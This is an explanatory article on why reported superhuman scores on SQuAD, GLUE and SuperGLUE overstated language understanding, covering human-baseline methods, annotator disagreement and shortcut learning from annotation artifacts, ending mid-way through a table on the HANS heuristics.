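# Why high static benchmark scores overstated progress in language understanding

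## What did GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD test, and how quickly did models pass the human scores?

SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE test how well a computer program handles written English. Researchers at Stanford, New York University and several partner institutions released them between 2016 and 2019, and for some years they were among the most widely used measures of progress in language models. Each test has a human baseline, the score that people obtained under a stated procedure. Models passed this baseline on the two versions of SQuAD in 2018 and early 2019, on GLUE by July 2019 and on SuperGLUE in early 2021. In the same years, researchers found that small changes to the questions, which would hardly trouble a human reader, made high-scoring models fail.

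All three are static benchmarks, meaning that each has a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that every developer reuses unchanged. A benchmark is a specific dataset and metric meant to measure a task, which is a skill such as reading comprehension. People in the field often use the two words interchangeably (GLUE's "nine tasks" are nine datasets), which makes it easy to conclude from "the model beat people on SQuAD" that "the model reads better than people".

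### Training and scoring

From late 2018 the leading models were trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers train a model on a huge amount of unlabelled text, typically by hiding words and adjusting the model to predict them. In fine-tuning, they train it further on labelled examples from one benchmark, such as questions paired with correct answers. BERT, which Google released in October 2018, is the best-known model trained this way. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a fresh copy of BERT for each part of their benchmark, *SuperGLUE*, with at most ten passes over the examples. A fine-tuned model has therefore already been trained on items from the same collection as the test.

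Since a model can memorise its training examples, developers score it on a held-out test set, which they don't use in training. SQuAD's test set is secret, so developers send their program to Stanford, which runs it. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, they download the test items, upload the model's predictions to a website and receive a score. SuperGLUE's rules allow two submissions a day and six a month, because a developer with unlimited tries could tune a model to the hidden answers by trial and error. A public leaderboard then ranks the scores.

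This procedure assumes that training and test items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same source. If that holds, the test score estimates how often the model will be right on new items from that source, but not on items from elsewhere. SQuAD follows this pattern closely. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) split 536 Wikipedia articles at random, with 80% going to training, 10% to development (where developers tune their models) and 10% to the test. GLUE departs from the pattern in places. For example, one of its datasets has a test section with sentences from genres that are not in the training data.

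### SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset tests extractive question answering, in which a program answers a question by marking a span of words in a given passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers, people paid to do small online jobs, and asked each to write up to five questions on a Wikipedia paragraph and highlight the answers. They encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words and blocked copying and pasting. They collected 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one passage explains that precipitation is condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity".

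There are two metrics. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one of the reference answers collected from crowdworkers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Let P be the share of the words in the program's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and R the share of the reference answer's words that the program found; then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the program marks "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores articles and punctuation, so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is zero. If a question has several reference answers, the best F1 counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. The example comes from Rajpurkar and colleagues, who found that most human "errors" were similar disagreements about where an answer begins and ends. On the original version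 of SQuAD, people scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, while the strongest program in the 2016 paper scored 51.0 on F1. The official human scores for version 1.1, on which developers later competed, are 82.3 and 91.2.

In SQuAD 1.1 the passage always contains the answer, so a program can do well by picking the span that looks most related to the question. To prevent this, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer, creating SQuAD 2.0. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions so that each passage offered a tempting wrong answer. For example, a paragraph on American wildlife law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and the question asks for the treaty's name, which the paragraph never gives. A program earns credit on these questions only by abstaining. The best of the three systems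 tested scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5 and a program that always abstained would have scored 48.9.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, combines a model's scores on nine existing English datasets into one number. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) designed it to favour models whose knowledge of language carries over from one kind of problem to another, so they included some datasets with little training data. In one dataset, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a film review is positive or negative. Three test whether it can tell if two sentences or questions mean the same thing. The other four test natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis).

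In a typical natural language inference (NLI) item, the premise is a news sentence reporting that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident." The correct answer is that the premise does not imply the hypothesis. Reeve did have an accident, so anyone who answers from general knowledge gets the item wrong.

The GLUE score is the unweighted mean of the nine dataset scores, so a set of 391,000 question pairs from the website Quora counts as much as a set of 146 pronoun puzzles. Wang and colleagues also wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 NLI items, which doesn't count toward the score, to find out what a model gets wrong. In one item, the premise is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and the hypothesis is "I have never seen a hummingbird." On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the best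 of the early models scored 28 on this set, and a group of language researchers scored 80.

SuperGLUE has the same design as GLUE but uses eight harder datasets, two of them carried over from GLUE. Its makers received about 30 proposals through a public call and rejected those that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without long training. The selected datasets include yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, paragraphs with questions that require facts from several sentences, and pairs of sentences in which the model must decide whether a shared word has the same meaning ("room and board", "nailed boards across the windows"). In the dataset on cause and effect, one premise is that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass, and the model must choose whether the likelier cause is that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut.

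When SuperGLUE launched, BERT with some extra training scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. The 18-point gap was partly a result of the designers choosing datasets on which BERT did poorly and people did well, so it does not measure how far machines were behind people in understanding English overall.

### How fast the gaps closed

The SQuAD dates below come from Stanford's official leaderboard. The 2021 SuperGLUE entry comes from Codesota, a third-party website that tracks benchmark results.

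| Benchmark | Human score | Best model in the launch paper | First model score above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, exact match | 82.3 | 40.4 (version 1.0) | 82.7, 3 January 2018 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 91.2 | 51.0 (version 1.0) | 91.7, 26 September 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0, exact match | 86.8 | 63.4 | 87.1, 20 March 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 89.45 | 66.3 | 89.47, 20 March 2019 |
| GLUE | 87.1 | 70.0 | 88.4, by early July 2019 |
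| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | 71.5 | 90.3, early 2021 |

On 3 January 2018, a system from Microsoft Research Asia became the first to beat the human exact-match score on SQuAD, by about a third of a point, or some 33 of the 9,533 questions in the test set. Alibaba followed two days later with a smaller margin. On F1, which is more forgiving about where an answer begins and ends, Microsoft's system was still almost three points behind people, and no model matched the human score until September. BERT clearly passed it in October 2018, with 93.2 F1. Models also passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0, introduced as a harder replacement, less than ten months after the first leaderboard entries, although the margin on F1 was only 0.02 points.

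A model passed the human score on GLUE about fifteen months after the benchmark's launch. The best score was 70.0 at launch, and OpenAI's first GPT model later reached 72.8 and BERT 80.2. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a best score of 83.9 as of 24 May 2019 and tested whether models still had room to improve. Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts, gave them short instructions and 20 examples per dataset, and measured a human score of 87.1. About six weeks later, the best model scored 88.4.

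That 88.4 is an average, and the top model exceeded the human estimate on only four of the nine datasets, according to the SuperGLUE paper. On one of the inference datasets, the best models were still almost eight points behind people. Models had long done so badly on the 146 pronoun puzzles that many developers submitted the more common answer for all of them, which was correct 65.1% of the time. Then, within a few months, several groups found a way to generate additional training examples by rule, and accuracy rose to 90.4%. A model that improved by that full amount on this one small dataset would have added 2.8 points to its GLUE average, more than twice the 1.3 points by which the top model beat people. On the diagnostic set, the models had improved to 42, still far below the 80 for human experts, and on some kinds of sentence they performed at or below chance.

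Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on GLUE to larger models, more computing power, more data and better model design. The same approach worked on SuperGLUE almost immediately. According to Codesota, the model T5 scored 89.3 in 2019, the year the benchmark opened, half a point below the human score of 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score with 90.3. Codesota's figures need some caution, because the site lists BERT at 80.5, while the SuperGLUE paper reports 69.0 for plain BERT. BERT's score on the older GLUE is close to 80.5, so the site may have confused the two benchmarks. Its human score does match the paper.

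### What people claimed for the scores

The benchmarks' makers underestimated each time how soon models would match human scores. In 2016 Rajpurkar and colleagues expected the remaining gap between models and humans on SQuAD to be "harder to close" than the first part. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that solving GLUE was beyond existing methods, and in 2019 that the gaps on SuperGLUE would be "challenging to close".

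By mid-2018 programs had beaten people on SQuAD's exact match metric, but Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in the SQuAD 2.0 paper that such systems were "still far from true language understanding". The SuperGLUE paper claims only that the best GLUE models surpassed "non-expert humans". It maintains that there was still plenty of room for improvement towards GLUE's larger goals, but no longer treats GLUE as a way to measure that improvement.

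The public leaderboards include fewer of these qualifications. Stanford lists "Human Performance" in the top row of its SQuAD table, above dozens of models with higher scores, so readers can easily conclude that the models have surpassed people. Codesota titles its SuperGLUE chart "The Road to Parity". A score above the human line means that a model scored higher than one group of people on one dataset and one metric, under particular conditions (the GLUE annotators had those 20 examples to learn from). "Parity", with no mention of these limits, implies that models match people at the task itself.

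Competition on all three benchmarks has since died down. In a May 2024 copy of Stanford's SQuAD leaderboard, the top F1 scores were 95.7 on version 1.1, from July 2021, and 93.2 on version 2.0, from June 2021. The latest entry was from September 2023. The SuperGLUE record is 91.3, from 2022. Codesota's *GLUE & SuperGLUE* page lists both as effectively retired since late 2022, with no submissions from the developers of the most advanced models, who had turned to newer benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA.

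## How were the human scores measured, and were they a fair comparison?

The first models to outscore people did so by at most 1.3 points. With margins this small, the comparison depends a lot on who the people were, how much they practised and how the researchers turned their answers into a score. Each benchmark's makers handled these differently.

### How people took the tests

For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired workers through an online platform. Each worker first labelled 20 practice items from the dataset and could press a button to see the correct labels. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not continue, but this was a weak filter because they could change their answers after seeing the labels. The rest labelled a random sample of 500 test items per dataset (145 for the pronoun puzzles). Five people labelled each item, and their majority answer became the human answer.

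Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four of SuperGLUE's eight datasets from earlier papers and measured the other four themselves. Their workers practised on up to 30 items, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the test. Five workers then labelled each of 100 random test items, or all 146 for the pronoun dataset.

For SQuAD 1.1, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two extra answers to each test question from workers, whom they advised to answer five questions in two minutes. For the human score, they scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, without pooling. A model's answer can match any of the collected answers, so the person has one fewer answer to match.

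Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) compared these procedures in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They argue that the SQuAD 1.1 method probably underestimates human performance. The table draws mainly on their comparison.

| Test | Items that people answered | How researchers formed the human score | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
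| GLUE | up to 500 per dataset | majority of five | $17 |
| SuperGLUE, the makers' own four datasets | 100 each (146 pronoun items) | majority of five | $23.75 |
| SuperGLUE, word meanings | 300 of 1,400 | average of individual scores | not given |
| SuperGLUE, multi-sentence reading (MultiRC) | 166 questions | majority of four | unknown |
| SuperGLUE, news passages (ReCoRD) | 10,000 | not given | $3.60 |
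| SQuAD 1.1 | whole test set | one worker against the others | $9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | whole test set | majority, 4.8 answers on average | $10.50 |

Pooling answers usually raises scores, because one person's mistake is usually outvoted. The human score on GLUE comes from the pooled answers of a small group of non-experts, so an individual worker would probably have scored lower. On SuperGLUE's word-meaning dataset, the human score is an average of individual scores, so a group vote might have done better than the reported 80.0.

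### Where people led on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman compared their workers with BERT and with BigBird, a variant of BERT that led the GLUE leaderboard in May 2019. The last two columns cover only items that all five workers answered the same way. For datasets with two GLUE metrics, the table shows only the first, but the averages include both.

| Dataset | People | BERT | BigBird | People, unanimous items | BERT, unanimous items |
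|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | 83.6 | 69.2 |
| Film reviews | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Paraphrases | 80.8 | 85.4 | 88.2 | 90.2 | 88.9 |
| Sentence similarity | 92.7 | 87.6 | 89.5 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| Quora question pairs | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| Inference, many genres (MNLI) | 92.0 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| Inference from SQuAD questions | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
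| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 |
| Pronoun puzzles | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 |
| **GLUE average** | **87.1** | **80.5** | **83.9** | **93.7** | **83.5** |

People led both models on six of the nine datasets, and the models led on paraphrases, Quora pairs and the inference dataset made from SQuAD. BigBird's score on that last dataset comes from a slightly easier revision of the test. The human lead over BigBird in average score depended on one dataset, the pronoun puzzles, where both models did no better than a program that always gives the more common answer. On the other eight datasets, BigBird averages 86.2 and people average 85.9.

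On the unanimous items, the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points, and people were ahead on eight of the nine datasets. Nangia and Bowman used this comparison to separate two explanations for human errors. If an item is hard or ambiguous, removing it should help BERT as well. If the instructions were unclear, removing the item should mainly help people, because BERT had learned the labels from thousands of examples. People gained 6.6 points and BERT gained 3.0, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. However, the filter favours people because it keeps only the items on which they agreed, so 10.2 is no better an estimate of the true gap than 6.6.

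Declerck and colleagues note that on some datasets systems scored lower on the unanimous items than on the full test, and infer that the systems had learned quirks shared by the training and test items. The table gives this inference little support. BERT's accuracy fell only on the pronoun puzzles, where its full-test accuracy had matched that of always giving the more common answer, so a change in the mix of labels is enough to explain the drop.

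### Labels that people could not guess

The Quora dataset shows most clearly how a model can outscore people without reading better than they do. Each item is a pair of questions, labeled by whether they ask the same thing. "How do you know if you're in love?" and "How can you know if you're in love or just attracted to someone?" are labeled as the same question. So are questions about the "best and affordable resorts in Goa" and "affordable and safe beach resorts in Goa". But asking which European countries offer mostly free university education to Indian citizens is labeled as different from asking which countries offer free education to Indian students.

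A careful reader could defend either label for most of these pairs. Nangia and Bowman did not have the original labellers' instructions and could not find a short rule that matched the labels. Their workers saw 20 examples, while BERT and BigBird trained on 364,000, enough to learn patterns in how strictly the labellers judged different kinds of differences, including patterns nobody had written down.

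Nangia and Bowman tested this explanation by giving BERT less training data. With 1,000 Quora examples, its accuracy was 77.8%, below the human score of 80.4%. With 5,000 it was 82.2%, and with the full training set 89.3%. BERT's lead on the paraphrase dataset also disappeared at 1,000 examples. Across all of GLUE, BERT averaged 68.5 when it had at most 500 examples per dataset, almost 19 points below people who had seen 20 examples.

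It is still unclear what a fair comparison would be, since people bring decades of experience with English to the test and developers built BERT to learn from large datasets. But a score that depends on learning one dataset's conventions is weak evidence of understanding English in general, and the workers had almost no chance to learn those conventions.

Human scores also depend on expertise. On the grammaticality dataset, Nangia and Bowman's workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3. Using the students' score would raise the human GLUE average by about half a point, to 87.6. The model that scored 88.4 in July 2019 would still have beaten it.

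### When careful readers disagree

Clearer instructions would not remove every disagreement. People may disagree, for example, about whether "I ate a burrito" implies that the speaker ate a sandwich. *How do we fix natural language understanding evaluation?* (Bowman, 2020), a set of slides by one of the makers of GLUE and SuperGLUE, gives this example. Bowman thought that models were probably better than people at predicting the most common human answer, and he asked whether this made them look artificially good.

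A small calculation shows how it could. Suppose that 60% of careful readers would give answer A to an item and 40% would give answer B, and that the test's makers set the reference label by asking five people and taking the majority. The label then comes out as A about 68% of the time. A model that always answers A is right 68% of the time. A single reader matches the label only 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.32 = 54% of the time, and a new committee of five manages 57%. In general, if the label is A with probability q and a reader answers A with probability r, the model's advantage over the reader is

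(1 − r)(2q − 1).

The model has no advantage if every reader answers A, but it has one whenever readers split and the labels lean towards A. To gain it, the model only has to learn from training examples which way labellers tend to lean.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, measured how often readers split in this way. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five natural language inference datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate, on a sliding scale, how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One assumed a single true answer with random noise around it, and the other allowed several clusters of answers. They then checked which model better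 predicted the held-back ratings. Careless rating would produce scatter, which extra clusters would not help to predict.

For most pairs a single answer was enough, but 20% had a second cluster of judgments with more than a fifth of the total weight. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something implies using force. Their judgments spread out further when they had a whole paragraph of context, although Pavlick and Kwiatkowski caution that longer texts also make the job more tiring.

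If one test item in five split readers 60 to 40, and everyone got the rest right, the always-A model would score 93.7, a committee of five 91.3 and a single reader 90.7. The model's 2.3-point lead over the committee would be larger than the margins by which models first passed people on GLUE and SuperGLUE. These figures are an illustration, since the 20% comes from a few hundred short pairs and many real splits are more lopsided. If the items split 80 to 20, the model's lead over the committee would fall by more than half.

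On the pairs from MNLI, which is part of GLUE, the majority label from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's raters matched the dataset's original label only 70.7% of the time. BERT, trained on the rest of MNLI, matched the original label 81.8% of the time and the new majority label only 68.7% of the time. On four of the five datasets, BERT matched the original labels more often than the new panel of dozens of people did. The exception was one of the small RTE datasets, where BERT had little training data. Part of the human shortfall is because the researchers had to divide the raters' sliding scale into sections to get labels.

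*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) traces disagreements between annotators to uncertain sentence meanings, gaps in the guidelines and the annotators' individual behaviour. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski proposed scoring models on how well they predict the whole spread of human answers, but according to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), most research on natural language inference still assumes one true label. Bowman suggested building tests on which people agree at least 99% of the time.

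### SuperGLUE: small samples, wrong labels and low pay

Declerck and colleagues compared the five best systems on SuperGLUE with people and found that a system was ahead on six of ten sets. Two of the ten are diagnostic sets that don't count towards the score, and systems led on five of the eight that do. The sixth win is doubtful because it is on a diagnostic set for gender bias, where the measure appears to be the share of paired items that get the same answer whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". Wang and colleagues warned that a program can score 100 on this measure by always giving the same answer. VEGA v2, the system that scored 100, scored −0.4 on the other diagnostic set, where zero is chance.

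The largest of these leads was on MultiRC, in which a reader judges several candidate answers to each question about a paragraph. People scored 81.8 F1 and the best system 89.6. Declerck and colleagues found contradictory reference labels in this dataset. One paragraph reports that the art collector Cornelius Gurlitt died at 81. The reference labels mark the candidate answers "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as true, but "81" and "80" as false. In BoolQ, a yes/no dataset, one passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes.

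Errors like these lower the human score, but they do not necessarily help a model. If the wrong labels are random, people and models lose the same items. A model gains only if the errors follow a pattern that also occurs in the training data. Declerck and colleagues believe this happens, but they picked their examples by hand and did not count the errors, so their study does not show how much of the 7.8-point gap on MultiRC comes from bad labels.

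They say the most glaring problem is that people and systems took different tests. On BoolQ, for example, people answered 100 of the 3,245 test questions. This objection is weaker than it sounds because a random sample doesn't favour either side, but a small one does make the human score noisy. With 100 questions and a score of 89.0, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way, so people could easily be level with the best system, which scored 92.4. A shift of one standard error in the human BoolQ score would alone move the human SuperGLUE average by about 0.4 points, close to the half-point by which DeBERTa passed the human score in 2021.

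The word-meaning dataset also has doubtful labels. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged six of its items, and on three the majority disagreed with the reference label. Seventeen people thought that "fall" has different meanings in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", but the dataset treats them as the same. People still led on this dataset, by 80.0 to 77.7, so doubtful labels do not always put a model ahead.

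Low pay may also have lowered the human scores. Declerck and colleagues suggest that pay of $3.60 an hour is one reason the best system beat people on ReCoRD, by 96.4 to 91.7. This is plausible, but no one has repeated the test at a higher wage.

### What the benchmarks' makers claimed for these scores

The benchmark makers anticipated much of this criticism. Nangia and Bowman called their human scores "a conservative estimate" in their title and expected people with more training to score higher. Wang and colleagues called their baselines "admittedly conservative" and said they depended on how clear the instructions were and how much effort the workers made. They also left datasets out of SuperGLUE when the human baseline looked too weak, including a set of paraphrase pairs on which BERT scored 91.9% and their workers 84%.

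Nangia and Bowman wanted to know whether models still had room to improve, and a conservative estimate of human performance is enough for that. A model that scores below a low estimate is certainly below people, though one that scores above it may still be below what well-prepared people can do. The makers' defence is therefore sound for their own papers, but it does not justify treating the human score on a leaderboard as the limit of human ability, as some readers did.

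Declerck and colleagues also write that, without better experiments, nobody can claim that people are still ahead. They set ChatGPT aside because, without fine-tuning, it scored below people on these tests at the time. For SQuAD, Miller and colleagues had already collected a stronger human baseline in 2020.

### How researchers collect human baselines now

Recent proposals for testing AI systems address several of these problems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same tasks, instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. GLUE met neither condition. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on cognitive science and recommends that researchers first decide which aspect of human behaviour they want a model to match.

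For harder tasks, researchers now recruit specialists. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test, paid biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience $200 per completed task and allowed up to five hours for each. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing experiments, paid each of 24 experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task with the same time and computing budget as the AI, and the best attempt became the baseline. SQuAD 1.1, by contrast, measured human ability by one worker's answer to each question, at a suggested pace of 24 seconds per question.

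Whether humans or AI systems score higher can depend on how much time they are given. *K-Bench* (2026) cites RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark on which AI agents beat human experts when both had two hours but lost to them when both had eight. A human baseline without a stated time limit is therefore hard to interpret. *K-Bench* itself has no human baseline, and it acknowledges that the gap between the systems and human performance is therefore unknown.

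Researchers also have to decide whether human participants may use AI. *ABC-Bench* banned it, checked screenshots, and compared submissions with model-written answers. *TasteVal* let experts use an AI model to write code, but not to design experiments or interpret results. For *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents, two people attempted each task with an AI coding assistant and a soft limit of four hours. The system trailed the better of the two on most tasks. That baseline measures people working with AI, so it can't show how far the system is from an unaided person.

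Not every recent baseline meets these standards. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Its researchers recruited people through their professional networks and cannot give an exact number of participants. They collected 733 attempts and used only the 495 correct ones to estimate how long each problem takes a person. The times therefore reflect only people who solved the problem, who may be unusually able when the problem is hard.

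Readers can only judge a human baseline if they know how researchers obtained it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. Developers with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with this standard and finds noticeable differences between what the companies reported and what the standard requires.

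## How can a model score well without the skill the test was meant to measure?

A model can score well by using shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on most test items without the intended skill. For example, a model might learn that sentences containing the word "nobody" nearly always have a particular label. It gets the same credit for using that pattern as for working out what a sentence implies. Shortcuts help explain how the models of 2018 and 2019 could score nearly as well as people and still fail on very simple sentences.

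### How a worker's habit becomes a model's rule

The best-studied shortcuts come from natural language inference (NLI). Its standard training datasets were the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which uses image captions as premises, and MNLI, the many-genre dataset in GLUE. To build both, researchers showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false.

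Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, concluded that workers probably relied on a few habits to write these hypotheses quickly. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote the true hypothesis by making the scene vaguer ("at least three people"). For the hypothesis that might be true, the worker added a purpose (she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family"). For the false one, the worker added "not".

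The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. SNLI's guidelines gave workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and sample hypotheses about animals outdoors, puppies running to catch a stick, and pets sitting on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of a true hypothesis in SNLI, and purpose phrases like "to catch a stick" suggest one that might be true. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning clues to the answer that come from how people wrote the items.

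The dataset's makers then divide the items into training and test sets, and if both come from the same source, as the i.i.d. assumption requires, both contain the same habits. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to give the correct label of each training item a higher probability, but it doesn't check whether the model used the premise. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" in SNLI's training data are contradictions. A model that learns to answer "contradiction" whenever this word appears gets nearly all of these items right, in both the training and test sets.

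A model can score well without the intended skill even when every label is correct. Gururangan and colleagues point out that artifacts are a problem with the mix of items, in which certain words appear with one answer far too often. Checking the labels one by one would therefore not reveal them.

### A classifier that never reads the premise

Gururangan and colleagues tested how much the hypotheses give away by training a simple text classifier on them alone. The classifier treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs. Because it doesn't receive the premise, any accuracy above chance must come from artifacts. Always choosing the most common of the three labels is right about 35% of the time, but the classifier was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test items. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres that were in its training data and 52.3% on genres that were not. Since accuracy fell so little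 in unfamiliar genres, the patterns probably have more to do with how workers write than with the subject matter.

The table shows some of the words that signal each label, with figures from Liu and colleagues.

| Label | Word in the hypothesis | Share of SNLI training hypotheses with this word that have the label |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the premise | outdoors | 78.8% |
| | animal | 68.5% |
| Left open | vacation | 91.0% |
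| | favorite | 88.7% |
| Contradicted | Nobody | 99.7% |
| | cats | 93.4% |
| | naked | 88.7% |

"Cats" is probably on the list because many of the original photos show dogs, and a worker who needs a false statement can change the animal. "Naked" contradicts any description of clothing. None of these words is very common, so the classifier's accuracy comes from many small patterns, including length. In SNLI, the premise leaves open about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words and implies about half of those with five or fewer.

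These results show that a model could score well above chance by using artifacts, but a model that also receives the premise might ignore them. To check this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the strongest of the three NLI models they tested, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

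Gururangan and colleagues conclude that these models get most of their success from the easy items. But easy items make up two thirds of SNLI's test set, so a model that was equally good at both kinds would also get most of its right answers there. The gap of more than 20 points between accuracy on easy and hard items is better evidence, though it may overstate the effect because items with wrong or disputed labels tend to end up among the hard ones. A model that gets 72.7% of the hard items right must also be using the premise much of the time, since the hypothesis-only classifier gets all of them wrong by definition.

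Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in BERT. They used a stricter division, counting an item as hard only if every known pattern in its hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. BERT scored 90.5% on SNLI overall, 98.2% on the easy items and 71.2% on the hard ones.

### BERT and the word "not"

In some datasets, shortcuts can account for nearly all of a model's success. Niven and Kao studied one such dataset in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model has to pick between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". The first supports the claim,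 and the second would support its opposite.

People without training in the task averaged 79.8%, and BERT's best run reached 77.0%. Niven and Kao were surprised, since the items seem to require knowledge about the world that nobody had given the model. They looked for words that might give the answer away and described each one with two numbers. A word's coverage ξ is the share of items in which it occurs in only one of the two warrants. Its productivity π is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct. A model that picks the warrant with the word, and guesses when the word doesn't help, scores

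ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2.

The strongest cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61% across the whole dataset, which gives an expected score of 57%. On the test set, its productivity is only 52%, and the expected score is about 52%. So "not" alone explains little of BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot", and BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, which suggests that it had learned subtler combinations of cues.

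Niven and Kao then gave BERT only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason. This left no argument to understand, yet BERT's best run still reached 71.2%. The best run reached 75.0% with the reason added and 73.2% with the claim added instead. They add these two gains to the 71.2% and conclude that cues account for the entire 77%. This sum is shaky because it combines the best runs of different experiments, and BERT's results varied a lot from run to run. The median was 71.2% with the full argument and 67.5% with the warrants alone.

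They got much stronger evidence by adding a mirrored copy of every item, with the claim negated and the other warrant as the correct answer. For example, when the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Every warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so its words alone can't predict the answer. A model that understood the arguments would do as well as before, but BERT's best run fell to 53.3% and its median to 50.5%, with chance at 50%.

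The dataset's makers had tried something similar in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017). When they added mirrored items to the training data, their neural models did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that looking at words and phrases is not enough for the task. Niven and Kao's results suggest another explanation, that the mirrored items had removed the cues the models were learning from.

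Niven and Kao write that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is a fair description of what BERT learned from their dataset, which has only 1,210 training items. Their result doesn't show what the same model could learn from more arguments, or from arguments without the cues in this dataset.

### HANS: testing rules that usually work

Hypothesis-only classifiers reveal shortcuts that ignore the premise, but a model can also use superficial rules to compare the two sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models relied on three such rules. To test this, they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a challenge set, which is a set of items designed to expose one suspected weakness.

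| Rule | Answer "implied" if... | Example where the rule fails | MNLI training items that support the rule | MNLI training items that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
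| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete phrase or clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

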